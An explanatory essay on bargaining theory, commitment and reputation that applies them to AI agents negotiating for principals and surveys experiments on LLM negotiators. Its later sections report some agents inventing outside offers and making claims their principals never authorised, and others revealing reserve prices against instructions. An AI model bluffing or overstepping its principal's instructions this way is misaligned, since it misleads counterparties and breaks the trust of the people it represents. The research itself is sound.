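Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 150 hours on a machine, and each can use at most 100 hours. Each person's payoff is the number of usable hours they get, in hundreds. The feasible set is every pair of payoffs (x, y) with x + y at most 1.5 and neither payoff above 1. Both rules give (0.75, 0.75), or 75 hours each.

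Ana now claims that she could use all 150 hours. This extends the frontier at her end, but none of the new options has a larger product, so the Nash solution stays at (0.75, 0.75), as the independence axiom requires. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now requires x/1.5 = y/1, so it moves to (0.9, 0.6). Ana gains 15 hours, all of which she can actually use.

Ana can usefully exaggerate only up to a point, since claiming that she could use 300 hours would not help her when only 150 exist. Ben can also cancel the effect by telling the same lie, which returns them to 75 hours each. As with risk, a party loses out when it reports honestly and the other does not.

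Neither rule is safer against every lie. In the square-root example, Ben gained 16.7 units under the Nash solution by hiding his caution, and only 11.8 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, but inflating an aspiration helps only under Kalai-Smorodinsky. An arbitrator choosing between them should consider which kind of claim is easier to check. The arbitrator might be able to use machine logs to check how many hours Ana can use, but would have no comparable record of her attitude to risk.

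### Fear of breakdown matters most

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that the link between boldness and bargaining success is fragile, because the theorem compares people whose attitudes differ in the same direction across every possible gamble. Someone who is more risk-averse than the other party about almost all gambles, but not those that involve a breakdown or a very bad deal, can be the tougher bargainer.

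In one of their examples, adapted here to the account, Ben is desperate for a deal but hardly cares which one he gets. His utility rises steeply from 0 to 0.9 over the first 10 units, then climbs slowly and linearly to 1 at 100 units. Among deals that give him more than 10, he is indifferent to risk, so over that range he is bolder than the Ben with square-root utility. Yet against a linear Ana he gets only 10 under either rule, while the square-root Ben got 33.3 or 38.2.

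Ben's weakness comes entirely from his fear of getting nothing. Under the Nash solution, a party's aversion to gambles among good outcomes does not affect how tough it is. Seeming calm about the talks failing therefore does more to make someone look inflexible than a general reputation for taking risks. This also makes the lie harder to expose, because Ben's investment record might show how he handles ordinary risks but is weak evidence of how badly he needs this agreement.

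### When caution pays

Caution can also help a party instead of hurting it if the agreement is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider deals that might leave a party worse off than no deal. A more risk-averse party needs better terms to accept such a deal.

Suppose Ana offers Ben a venture that will pay him either 200 or nothing, with equal chances, in return for a fixed fee that he owes either way. When both have linear utility, the Nash solution sets the fee at 50, which leaves Ben with 50 on average. Now suppose Ben is mildly risk-averse, with utility 1 − e^(−y/200), where y is his gain or loss. If they were splitting a certain 100, his risk aversion would reduce his share from 50 to 47. But in the venture, it reduces the fee to about 40 and leaves him with about 60 on average.

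If Ben really is cautious, the extra 10 only compensates him for a risk he dislikes, and he would still prefer the sure 47. But if he is indifferent to risk and only pretends to be cautious, the extra 10 is pure gain. The profitable lie is now to feign caution rather than boldness, so an arbitrator who has learned to distrust displays of boldness would be watching for the wrong lie.

Experiments provide some support for both halves of this theory. The results of three experiments in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1988) fit the prediction that risk aversion is a disadvantage except when an agreement can turn out worse than disagreement. But the effects may have been smaller than those of focal points, which are splits that stand out to both sides, such as an even one. Murnighan and colleagues point out that this applies to the range of payoffs they studied.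 It suggests that in small disputes, convincingly appearing bold may matter less than an obvious round number.

*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) reports a later experiment in which pairs bargained over an uncertain sum, with one person keeping whatever was left after the other's payment. The people exposed to the risk obtained a premium for bearing it, sometimes large enough to make the uncertain sum better for them than a certain one. Contrary to the theory, the less risk-averse among them benefited most. Disagreements also became more common as the risk increased, which the standard formulas leave out.

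### Standoffs and rulings

How the parties reach an agreement can also change the result, and the formulas do not describe it. In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne studies a standoff in which two people each demand more than half of a stream of output. Nothing is produced until one gives in, and neither knows exactly how risk-averse the other is. As one would expect, more risk-averse people give in sooner.

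When bargainers belong to two separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and some members of one group become more risk-averse, surprisingly no one in the other group is better off, and some are worse off. In equilibrium, each group must concede at a rate that leaves its opponents indifferent between waiting and conceding. More cautious opponents will wait only if they expect a quicker concession, so the other group has to concede sooner on average. In a version where people also choose their opening demands, the bolder ones can gain by pretending to be cautious.

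Osborne finds the opposite when all the bargainers come from a single group. People then do better when their potential opponents become more risk-averse, as in Nash's model. He concludes that the effect can go either way, depending on how the negotiation is set up. His result for two groups depends on people being exactly indifferent about when to concede, and on selecting one equilibrium from many, so it is better evidence against a universal rule than for a new one. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* likewise finds that risk aversion can raise a bargainer's payoff when two people take turns making offers, even with full information.

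Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, question why attitudes to gambling should affect a settlement that involves no gamble, such as Ana and Ben's division of a fixed account. The usual answer is that each fears the talks will fail, but Nash's model doesn't include the probability of failure. Volij and Winter also try a different theory of choice, in which people can dislike risk but value every extra dollar equally. Under that theory, the Nash solution gives two risk-averse people the same shares however risk-averse they are.

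This difficulty is more serious for a ruling than for a forecast. In direct talks, Ben's fear of a collapse may well lead him to accept less, and a forecast should take that into account. But if an arbitrator with binding powers applies the Nash formula to honest reports, Ben loses 16.7 units because he fears a collapse that can no longer happen.

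## Binding oneself to a demand, and whether AI agents make it easier

Ana can also get more than half by making herself unable to accept less than 70. She does not have to invent an outside offer, threaten Ben or hide her tastes. If Ben knows she is bound and cares only about money, he takes the remaining 30, because the alternative is a frozen account. Both bargaining formulas take the set of possible agreements as given, but Ana shrinks that set to the agreements that give her at least 70. This works on someone who needs her consent. An arbitrator with binding powers does not need it, so a vow never to accept less than 70 does not help her, unless the arbitrator takes into account what she would lose by breaking it.

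### Strength through weakness

Schelling writes in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that in bargaining "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagines a buyer who would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house but wants it for 16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. Buying the house at 17,000 would now cost him 22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. The seller can see that the buyer's claim that he won't pay more than 16,000 is now true.

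Schelling noticed that the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell for 16,000 otherwise. The third person wins nothing at that price, so even a modest sum is attractive. A contract of this kind therefore holds only if the people who could release the buyer are hard to reach or have a reason to refuse.

An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling thought it far from obvious that negotiators should get the full authority and flexibility they often ask for, because their power often rests on being visibly unable to make concessions. Ana could send a lawyer with written instructions to sign for 70 or not at all, then board a ship and stay out of contact until the deadline. If Ben sees the instructions and knows nobody can change them in time, arguing with the lawyer is useless. An agent can also have different incentives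 from the person it represents. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more credibly than a driver can, because its reputation will affect disputes over later accidents.

Politicians and union leaders do something similar when they limit what they can agree to. Before wage talks, union officials may stir up their members so much that the officials would lose their posts if they settled for less than 2 dollars an hour. A government bound by a law it cannot change in time has a firmer position than one free to agree to anything. Schelling added that it is hard to be convincingly firm about an odd figure such as 2.07 dollars. It is easier to hold firm at a round number or on a principle, such as a rise in line with the cost of living.

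All this depends on communication. Suppose the two sides bargain by post, and a signed demand binds the sender at once, although the other side reads it only days later. Two letters with incompatible demands can then cross, and neither side can withdraw its demand. For the same reason, being unreachable can be an advantage. If Ana cannot receive Ben's messages, he cannot deter her from binding herself, and if he knows this, only his own restraint can prevent a deadlock.

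Even after Ana has committed herself, Ben can look for an interpretation of her demand that lets her settle for less without appearing to retreat, for instance by adding an item of uncertain value to the deal. Schelling advised helping an opponent find such an excuse, because someone who would lose too much face by conceding will not concede.

### When both sides bind themselves

Economists study the danger with the demand game. Each party names a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands total 100 units or less, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, meaning neither party could do better by changing only its own demand. The game therefore does not favour 50/50 over 70/30, and it penalizes two people who have different splits in mind.

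Suppose Ana and Ben can each commit to 70 or stay flexible. Two flexible people split the account evenly, and a flexible person gives way to a committed one. The payoffs are as follows, with Ana's first:

| | Ben stays flexible | Ben commits to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stays flexible | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Ana commits to 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

Ana gains by committing if she thinks there is less than a 40% chance that Ben has committed. If each is confident that the other hasn't committed, both commit and get nothing. The game also has an equilibrium in which each commits 40% of the time. Both then get nothing 16% of the time, and each gets 42 on average, which is 8 less than if neither could commit.

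### Why rational parties take the risk

In this table, nobody would commit if they were sure that the other had. Crawford gave a reason in 1982 why two rational people might both try anyway, which is that attempts at commitment sometimes fail. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, restates his model and reproduces its main results in a slightly simpler version, which works as follows:

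1. Both parties name their demands at the same time.
2. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns what it would cost to back down. The cost is either zero or so high that backing down is out of the question.
3. Each party then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered. If both accept, each gets what the other offered plus half of what is left over. If both stick, neither gets anything.

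Suppose each party has a 20% chance of finding itself stuck, independently of the other, and can ask for either 50 or 60. Their average payoffs are then:

| | Ben asks for 50 | Ben asks for 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for 50 | 50, 50 | 43.2, 52.8 |
| Ana asks for 60 | 52.8, 43.2 | 48, 48 |

If Ana asks for 60 and Ben for 50, there is a 16% chance that only she is stuck with her demand, in which case she gets 60. There is also a 16% chance that only he is stuck, and she then gets the 50 he left her. In 64% of cases both are free and meet halfway, which gives her 55. In the remaining 4% both are stuck and she gets nothing. She gets 52.8 on average, so asking for more than 50 is worth the risk. It is also worth the risk if Ben asks for 60. Both therefore ask for 60 and get an average of 48 each, when they would have had 50 each if both had asked for 50.

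Dutta proves that when the chance of getting stuck is below one half, every equilibrium of this game includes some risk of deadlock. More reliable commitments can remove that risk. If each party were stuck 80% of the time, incompatible demands would end in deadlock 64% of the time, so each would have a strong reason to ask for no more than the other side leaves. Crawford found that equilibria with no risk of deadlock typically exist in such cases. But Dutta shows that an equilibrium with some risk of deadlock also always exists unless commitments are certain to hold.

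When commitments rarely hold, some deadlock is unavoidable but negligible. If each party has a 2% chance of being bound to its demand, each asks for 51 in Dutta's construction, and both are bound in one of every 2,500 disputes. Consistent with this, Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both sides' power to commit shrinks to nothing, the outcome approaches a version of the Nash solution that can give the parties unequal weights.

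These conclusions depend on how one models backing down. Dutta also considers a model where the cost of backing down can take any value, from nothing to more than the whole account, and both parties observe it almost exactly. If both face the same cost, deadlock disappears. A greedier demand leaves less for the other side and so makes them more likely to stick, which discourages greed. By contrast, Dutta reports that Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) found unavoidable disagreement in a model where a device forces each party either to stick or to give in, with fixed probabilities. In a later model, which Dutta describes in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, bargainers who know each other well agree immediately. Theory therefore supports the claim that rational people may gamble on commitment, but it does not settle how often the gamble ends badly.

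### Passing for someone who never gives in

Ana may not need a bet or a lawyer if Ben suspects that she never gives in. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) presents the standard theory of this. Each party might be an obstinate type, who insists on a fixed share forever, and a rational party can imitate one. The result is a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by waiting and each hopes that the other will give up first.

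Suppose Ana and Ben each demand 70, so whoever gives in gets 30. Both have a discount rate of 0.1 per month, which means that each month of delay costs them about 10% of whatever they eventually get. Both know that there is a 10% chance that Ana is obstinate and a 1% chance that Ben is. The equilibrium follows in six steps:

1. Showing any flexibility amounts to giving in. Abreu and Gul prove that if Ben reveals that he is rational while Ana may still be obstinate, they settle almost immediately on nearly her terms. Each party therefore has only to decide when to give in.
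2. Ana compares giving in now with waiting. Putting off a payoff of 30 costs her 3 units a month. If Ben gives in while she waits, she gets 70 instead of 30, a gain of 40.
3. The cost and the expected gain balance if Ben gives in at a rate of 3/40, or 7.5% a month. If he gave in faster, she would always wait, and if he gave in more slowly, she would give up at once. By the same calculation, Ana must also give in at 7.5% a month to keep Ben indifferent.
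4. Only rational people give in, so anyone who holds out looks more and more obstinate. The probability that a silent party is obstinate grows by 7.5% a month, compounded continuously. Starting from 10%, it reaches certainty after about 31 months, and starting from 1%, after about 61.
5. Both probabilities have to reach certainty at the same moment. If Ana's got there first, a rational Ben would give in right then. Foreseeing this, Ana would stop giving in shortly beforehand, and the balance in step 3 would fail.
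6. Ben therefore has to catch up at the start. He gives in immediately with a probability of 1 − 0.01/0.10, or 90%.

One can check the last figure by imagining 100 people in Ben's position, one of whom is obstinate. If 90 give in at once, the obstinate one is among the 10 who remain, so the chance that any one of them is obstinate has risen from 1% to 10%, the same as Ana's. The 90 who give in all come from the 99 rational people, so a rational Ben gives in at once about 91% of the time.

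*Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006), a set of lecture notes with the same title as the original paper, gives a formula for the payoffs. A rational Ana expects 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30, or 66, and a rational Ben expects 30. She gets 16 more than in an even split because of a one-in-ten suspicion that may well be false. Ben does not give in at once in 10% of cases, and half of those standoffs end within five months. The dispute never ends if both are obstinate, which happens once in 1,000 disputes.

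A reputation for obstinacy is valuable only if it is stronger than the other side's, so Ben would not do much better by acquiring the same reputation. If there were a 10% chance that he was obstinate too, neither would give in immediately, and each would expect only 30 units. Delay would waste the other 40.

A larger demand also makes a bluff less effective. If Ana demanded 80 and Ben thought she was just as likely to be obstinate about it, he would give in immediately only 68% of the time, and her expected payoff would fall from 66 to about 64. She would gain more by holding out and he would get less by giving in, so she would not have to concede as often to keep him waiting as he would to keep her waiting. She would therefore build her reputation for obstinacy more slowly than he would.

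### When obstinate people are rare

But Abreu and Gul also prove that delay disappears as obstinate types become very rare on both sides. If people might be obstinate about many different demands, their shares in this limit depend only on their patience. Ana's share approaches Ben's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. They each get half if they are equally patient, and Ben gets a third if his discount rate is twice Ana's.

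Ben's freedom to ask for less protects him. If both demanded 70, and the chances of obstinacy were 0.1% for Ana and 0.01% for him, he would still give in immediately 90% of the time, because only the ratio of those chances matters. But if he asks for 50 while she asks for 70, he builds his reputation faster than she does. Since both start with so little suspicion of obstinacy, their reputations take a long time to build, and his faster rate more than makes up for his lower starting point. Ana then becomes the one who gives in immediately, about 75% of the time, and Ben expects 45.

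With the original chances of 10% and 1%, the same modesty would not help him. He would still give in at the start 54% of the time and would still expect 30. The reassuring limit therefore applies only if obstinacy is much rarer than in the worked example.

Evidence on real bargaining suggests that obstinacy, or something like it, is not that rare. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, cite eBay data in which only about a third of haggling exchanges ended in immediate agreement and many failed altogether. These delays and failures could have other causes, such as uncertainty about what the item is worth to the other side. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, provide more direct evidence from a laboratory experiment in which they introduced obstinate types. The human subjects imitated these types, as the theory predicts. But according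 to Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, subjects also made more aggressive demands and held out for longer than the theory implies.

In theory, long delays can also occur when obstinate types are very rare. In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo 2023), a buyer does not know whether a seller has high or low production costs. If the two possible costs are far enough apart and low costs are likely enough, the buyer offers a price between them. A high-cost seller would lose money at that price, so he can credibly hold out and demand everything. Low-cost sellers would copy this demand unless a long delay followed it.

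Access to a court or an arbitrator changes what one side can infer when the other holds out. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, replace the obstinate type with one whose demand is justified and who takes it to a neutral third party as soon as the evidence is ready. If justified claimants usually file quickly, each month that Ana doesn't file gives Ben more reason to doubt that her demand is justified. When opportunities to file come quickly enough, she can't keep up her bluff and settles on Ben's terms at once.

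Ekmekci and Zhang find that when unjustified claims are the norm and many demands are possible, the rate at which these opportunities arrive replaces Ana's discount rate if it is higher. If both parties have a discount rate of 0.1 and the opportunities arrive at a rate of 0.3 a month, her share would fall from 50 to 25. Honest opponents do not always benefit this much. A bluffer with a middling reputation can sometimes gain by filing an unjustified claim, and if both sides can go to the third party very easily, disputes may drag on even when justified claims are rare.

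### One reputation, several disputes

In all these models, Ana negotiates only with Ben. Schelling thought a party with many negotiations under way has an advantage, because it can point to the damage that a concession in one would do to the others. A union that deals with many employers can therefore stake its reputation on a wage demand in a way that an employer with a single plant cannot.

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser reach a less encouraging conclusion with a version of Abreu and Gul's model in which a central party bargains with two opponents at once. Everyone sees every concession, and the central party is either obstinate in both disputes or in neither. If she gives in to one opponent, the other learns that she is flexible, so she has to give in there as well.

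Their formulas give the following expected payoffs for rational parties in two disputes, each over 100 units and with the same demands of 70 as before.

| | Chance of being obstinate | Payoff if the disputes are separate | Payoff if they are linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger opponent | 16% | 65 | 56 |
| Central party, both disputes together | 2% | 80 | 60 |
| Weaker opponent | 1% | 30 | 50 |

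In separate disputes, the central party yields to the stronger opponent but has the advantage over the weaker one, who gives in to her immediately half the time. Once the disputes are linked, the stronger opponent can wait while the other two hold out against each other. If the central party gives in, she now settles both disputes, so each month she waits delays two payoffs of 30 and she loses 6 units instead of 3. To keep her willing to wait, the weaker opponent has to give in at twice the previous rate, which also makes his reputation for obstinacy grow twice as fast while he holds out. For her reputation to keep pace with his, she has to give in to both opponents at the start half the time.

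The central party never gains from the link in this model. She loses from it if she is more feared than one opponent but less feared than the other, and nothing changes if she is at least as feared as both. This undermines the idea that a bluffer profits from a larger audience, but it does not quite refute Schelling, whose union has a real reason to stand firm, such as officials who would lose their posts. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser find that the central party can do even worse if the disputes follow one another, or if outsiders see that a deal has been made but not who gave in. In both cases she can lose even when all three parties start with equal reputations.

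Their examples are debtor governments and firms with several unions, and applying the result to AI is an inference. A single AI model that bargains for thousands of tenants resembles the central party, since the same trained system handles every dispute. If landlords share information and learn that it conceded in one building, they may expect it to concede in the next. If the model also faced a large landlord known for never conceding, a small landlord with hardly any reputation could get better terms, at the expense of the large landlord and perhaps of the tenants.

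The analogy is weakest on incentives. The central party in the model weighs a loss in one dispute against a gain in the other, because both are hers. Each tenant cares only about one flat and has no reason to hold out for the sake of strangers. Tenants can also give their delegates different instructions, and if landlords know this, they can infer little from one delegate's concession about what the next will do. So beliefs would probably spread from one dispute to another more readily than the rest of the mechanism.

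### Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

A lawyer with fixed instructions holds out for 70 whatever Ben does, but a computer program can be more selective about when it holds out. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how advanced AI systems might bargain if they could make credible commitments that humans cannot. DiGiovanni works on conflict between AI systems at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation.

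In this model, each side chooses a program to bargain for it. Each program receives information about the other, then outputs a demand and a fallback action, such as walking away or fighting. If the demands are compatible, the two sides divide the resource accordingly. If not, each carries out its fallback.

DiGiovanni gives the example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept this, and otherwise fights unless it gets at least half. If Ana uses this program against one that gives in to any firm demand, she gets all 100 units. If Ben uses a copy of hers, neither program can prove that the other would give in, so they can settle on 50 each. But if Ben's program insists on 60 no matter what, the programs fight. Conditions like these can spare a program's owner from having to commit first, but some pairs of programs will still be incompatible.

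Much of the bargaining takes place before either side has settled on a program. DiGiovanni lists three kinds of action that are available during this time:

- A side can make a partial commitment, which limits the programs it may later choose without selecting one. For example, an AI could hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to reason in a certain way, or its developer could write a strong norm of impartial bargaining into a public document that outsiders can audit.
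- It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other side's commitments.
- It can prepare, by thinking for longer or by developing better ways to commit.

Closing a channel is a modern version of Schelling's unreachable bargainer. Suppose Ana wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet bind herself to it. In the meantime, Ben might lock in a high demand, hoping that she will see it and adapt. If she makes sure that she cannot see it, and he knows this, he has less reason to try. The risk is that Ben reasons the same way and closes his own channel, so that each chooses without seeing what the other has done.

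Crawford's model and Abreu and Gul's both assume that the two sides reach an equilibrium, but DiGiovanni does not. This is a strong assumption, because each side's plan has to be a best response to what the other is really doing. Ben's 90% chance of giving in, for instance, is correct only if both parties agree on how likely each is to be obstinate and both expect the other to have worked through the same six steps. Two AI systems about to make irreversible commitments for the first time may have no shared history from which to form such expectations. In a follow-up essay, *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni argues that some common ways of framing bargaining problems are confused, and looks instead for explanations of how agents end up with incompatible demands.

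One such mechanism, described in the essay *The Commitment Races problem*, does not require greed. Two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the earlier example with a cap on Ben's share, Ana's AI could insist on her Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 62.5 and Ben's on his Nash share of 50, which add up to 112.5. Each would treat the other as the aggressor, and they would fight because they use different, though respectable, definitions of fairness.

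It is unclear whether it would help if agents could read each other's programs. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency could make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more tempting, but could also help agents avoid a breakdown. Some researchers hope to use transparency to reach agreements, called safe Pareto improvements (covered in a later section), that make failed talks less harmful to both sides without shifting bargaining power between them.

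DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, which removes the bluffing that drives Abreu and Gul's results. Only two agents interact at a time, so reputations do not carry over from one dispute to another. The model also omits developers' choices about how to train their systems. DiGiovanni acknowledges that none of these simplifications is trivial. Because the model yields no probabilities and no predicted split, it is more useful as a list of what could go wrong than as a forecast.

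### What AI agents can commit to today

DiGiovanni writes about capabilities that AI systems might develop, and most of the model remains conjecture. Some simpler forms of commitment are already possible. For example, anyone can tell an AI delegate to accept nothing below 70 and leave it to bargain unattended. The agents in Anthropic's Project Deal bargained unattended once trading had begun. The next section describes experiments on whether such agents hold out under pressure.

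A delegate of this kind satisfies only half of Schelling's requirement. Ana may have given it strict instructions, but she can usually rewrite them in seconds, and Ben knows it. Her lawyer's instructions worked because she was at sea and couldn't change them. Unless something prevents her from changing the software's instructions or replacing it with a more flexible agent, Ben can wait for her to do so. He may also be unable to see the instructions, and he has no more reason to believe what she says about them than any other claim she makes.

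Existing technology can fill part of this gap without AI. A smart contract is a program on a shared public ledger that holds money and pays it out under fixed conditions. Ana could deposit 40,000 dollars in one that destroys the deposit if she signs for less than 70, provided the contract could get reliable data on the deal's terms. This would be Schelling's bet without a third person for Ben to bribe. The two partners could also hand the whole negotiation to two short, published programs that each partner can inspect. A few dozen lines of ordinary code can express a rule such as "accept 50 or more if the other program does the same", and people can check what the code will do.

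Making a commitment that governs the AI model's own judgement is much harder. A large model has no line of code that sets the least it will accept. To treat the model's character as a commitment, Ben would need evidence of how it would respond to offers nobody has yet made, and assurance that nobody will retrain it. DiGiovanni lists interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a model's internal workings, as a possible future way to verify commitments. The list also includes fine-tuning (further training) to give a model a surrogate goal, a new goal adopted so that threats will target it instead of what the model's owner really cares about. Fine-tuning is routine, but using it to create a commitment that a rival can verify is still a proposal.

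The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on its first evaluations of whether models are willing to make such commitments. A model may be willing to commit but unable to, because its announcement that it will never accept less than 70 isn't binding if its user can open a new session.

For now, AI makes it easy to appoint a stubborn delegate but does little to prove that the person behind it cannot relent. A trading platform could change this without any advance in AI by letting each side set its agent's instructions only once and showing them to the other side. Ana's demand of 70 would then be as firm as if she had gone to sea. If Ben could lock in his own instructions before seeing hers, they would be playing the demand game again, and the account would stay frozen if both demanded 70.

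## How AI agents behave when they bargain for one side

If Ana tells an AI delegate to hold out for 70, it might present her position to Ben unchanged, soften it by conceding too early, or harden it by claiming limits she never set. Experiments have found all three. Small and older models often gave away more than they had to. Stronger models rarely accept a bad deal, and they seem to respond more to concrete instructions, such as an asking price, than to a request to be tough. Some also make false claims that their principal, the person they act for, never asked them to make.

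### A larger share or fewer deals

A tough delegate may win a larger share of each deal but reach fewer deals. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) separates these two effects. If a party gets nothing when talks fail, its average payoff is its agreement rate multiplied by its average share of the deals it reaches.

Suppose a mild delegate gets Ana 50 units in the 95% of disputes where it reaches a deal and nothing in the rest, for an average of 47.5. A tough delegate that gets her 60 units per deal has to reach a deal more than 79% of the time to do better. If Ana has an alternative worth 30 units, she loses less when talks fail, and the tough delegate does better with a deal rate of about 64%. A study that reports only the terms of completed deals therefore cannot show whether toughness helped.

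Zhang and colleagues put 13 AI agents through the same 1,800 price negotiations. The opponent is a program whose limit price, urgency and bargaining stance are hidden from the agent but known to the researchers. In some negotiations no price suits both sides, and the agent should leave without a deal. The leading models nearly always reach a deal when one is possible, but they differ in how much of the surplus they take. Deal rates alone are therefore no longer a good measure of how well a strong model bargains.

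The test provides little evidence about intransigence over time. Agents may not take back concessions, and the opponent is a program that follows fixed rules, so being stubborn in one negotiation cannot help an agent in a later one.

### Models that gave too much away

Most of the evidence for soft delegates comes from models that are now old. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and specially written statistical programs in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, from 10 cents to a dollar. They take turns proposing swaps, nine in all, and the other two accept or refuse. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90, both can gain by trading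 blue for green.

Qian and colleagues had 216 people play for real money. They then replayed the same games with groups of language-model agents, running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro (both May 2024 versions), and with groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs that estimate the other players' values from what they accept and refuse, then propose the swap with the best expected gain for themselves. They measured each group against the largest total gain that would leave nobody worse off. The Bayesian agents achieved 74–80% of it, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour game, the language models could reach 62%, close to people's 59%.

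The language models and the people reached similar results in different ways. The models made cautious, generous offers, which other copies of the same model usually accepted. People made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often. The Bayesian agents asked for the most and were often turned down, but still gained the most.

Players risked little by being tough in this game because a refusal used up only one of nine turns. Toughness would be riskier for Ana if she had a single chance to settle. Each group also contained only one kind of player, so a generous GPT-4o agent dealt only with equally generous partners, and the experiment did not test how much a Bayesian agent would have taken from it.

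Softness is easier to see in *LLM Rationalis?*, where Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, leaving a surplus of $10,000 to divide. Each model bargained against itself 100 times. The human results come from an earlier experiment with similar instructions.

| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of the surplus |
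|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

Sellers running on three of the four models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. A buyer that offers this minimum and gets it takes the whole surplus, though Shah and colleagues also criticize the buyers for fixing on that price instead of aiming at the middle. The same model could be a hard buyer and a soft seller, so calling it hard or soft makes little sense without naming its role.

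Shah and colleagues also measured rigidity, using an index that is high when a negotiator concedes in a short burst and low when it concedes steadily. Holding firm for most of the talks doesn't help an agent that then concedes everything at once. GPT-4o-mini's sellers scored 0.74, slightly higher than the human sellers' 0.72, yet they sold at the minimum price. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers scored almost zero and paid the lowest possible price.

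Some agents invented outside offers, which is the simplest way to overstate a fallback. The o4-mini agents did so 7% of the time and the GPT-4.1-nano agents 5%, compared with 3% for people. With 100 negotiations per model, that difference amounts to a few cases, but those cases show that an agent may bluff without being told to.

Principals in a strong bargaining position could not count on these agents to get them a better price. In another set of trials, Shah and colleagues varied the strength of each side's alternatives and the time pressure on it. When the agents had full information about the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4o-mini settled at 225,000 dollars and GPT-4.1-nano at 235,000, whether the seller's position was strong or weak. With o4-mini, sellers in a strong position got only 226,300, less than the 235,000 that sellers in a weak position got.

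Shah and colleagues conclude that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. They tested four small models from one company, and larger comparisons since then suggest that better models do negotiate better.

### Stronger models make fewer bad deals

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a buyer with private information about demand and a seller without it had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Each round of delay shrank the value of the deal. The agents knew the rules and the payoff formulas but got no advice on what to offer.

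The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the strongest tier in none. Conceding so much that a deal is worse than no deal therefore seems to be a weakness that more capable models have largely overcome.

The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, while fully rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. The delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the largest possible surplus. The strongest models took longer than the weakest, 3.25 rounds against 2.75, and found better contracts as a result. Liang and Xu think these models used the extra rounds to search for a good deal. Slow agreement is therefore weak evidence that a delegate is being stubborn.

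The split of the surplus depended more on which company had made the model than on how capable it was. When a model negotiated with itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's result could come from tough buying or soft selling. Soft selling seems to be at least part of the explanation, because Qwen kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller in matches between different companies' best models. In those matches, Google's Gemini took 67% as a buyer and kept 48% as a seller.

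Among one company's models, the more capable one did bargain better. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against an unchanged GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. But the Qwen model that did so badly as a seller was also highly capable, so a more capable delegate does not necessarily bargain harder.

The patience stated in each agent's instructions had by far the strongest influence on the split, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. Bargaining theory also predicts a larger share for the more patient side, but here a firm can give its delegate any degree of patience, regardless of how much the firm actually loses from delay. Exaggerating patience in this way is similar to falsely reporting inflexible preferences, except that the firm gives the false report to its own agent, which then bargains in good faith.

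The result probably overstates what a firm could gain this way. Both agents in the experiment had access to each other's stated patience and had no reason to doubt it. In a real negotiation, the other side would have to infer patience from offers and refusals or trust what the delegate says about it. Liang and Xu also found that the best patience setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so a firm can't safely assume that the most patient setting is best.

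### Tough instructions or a stronger model

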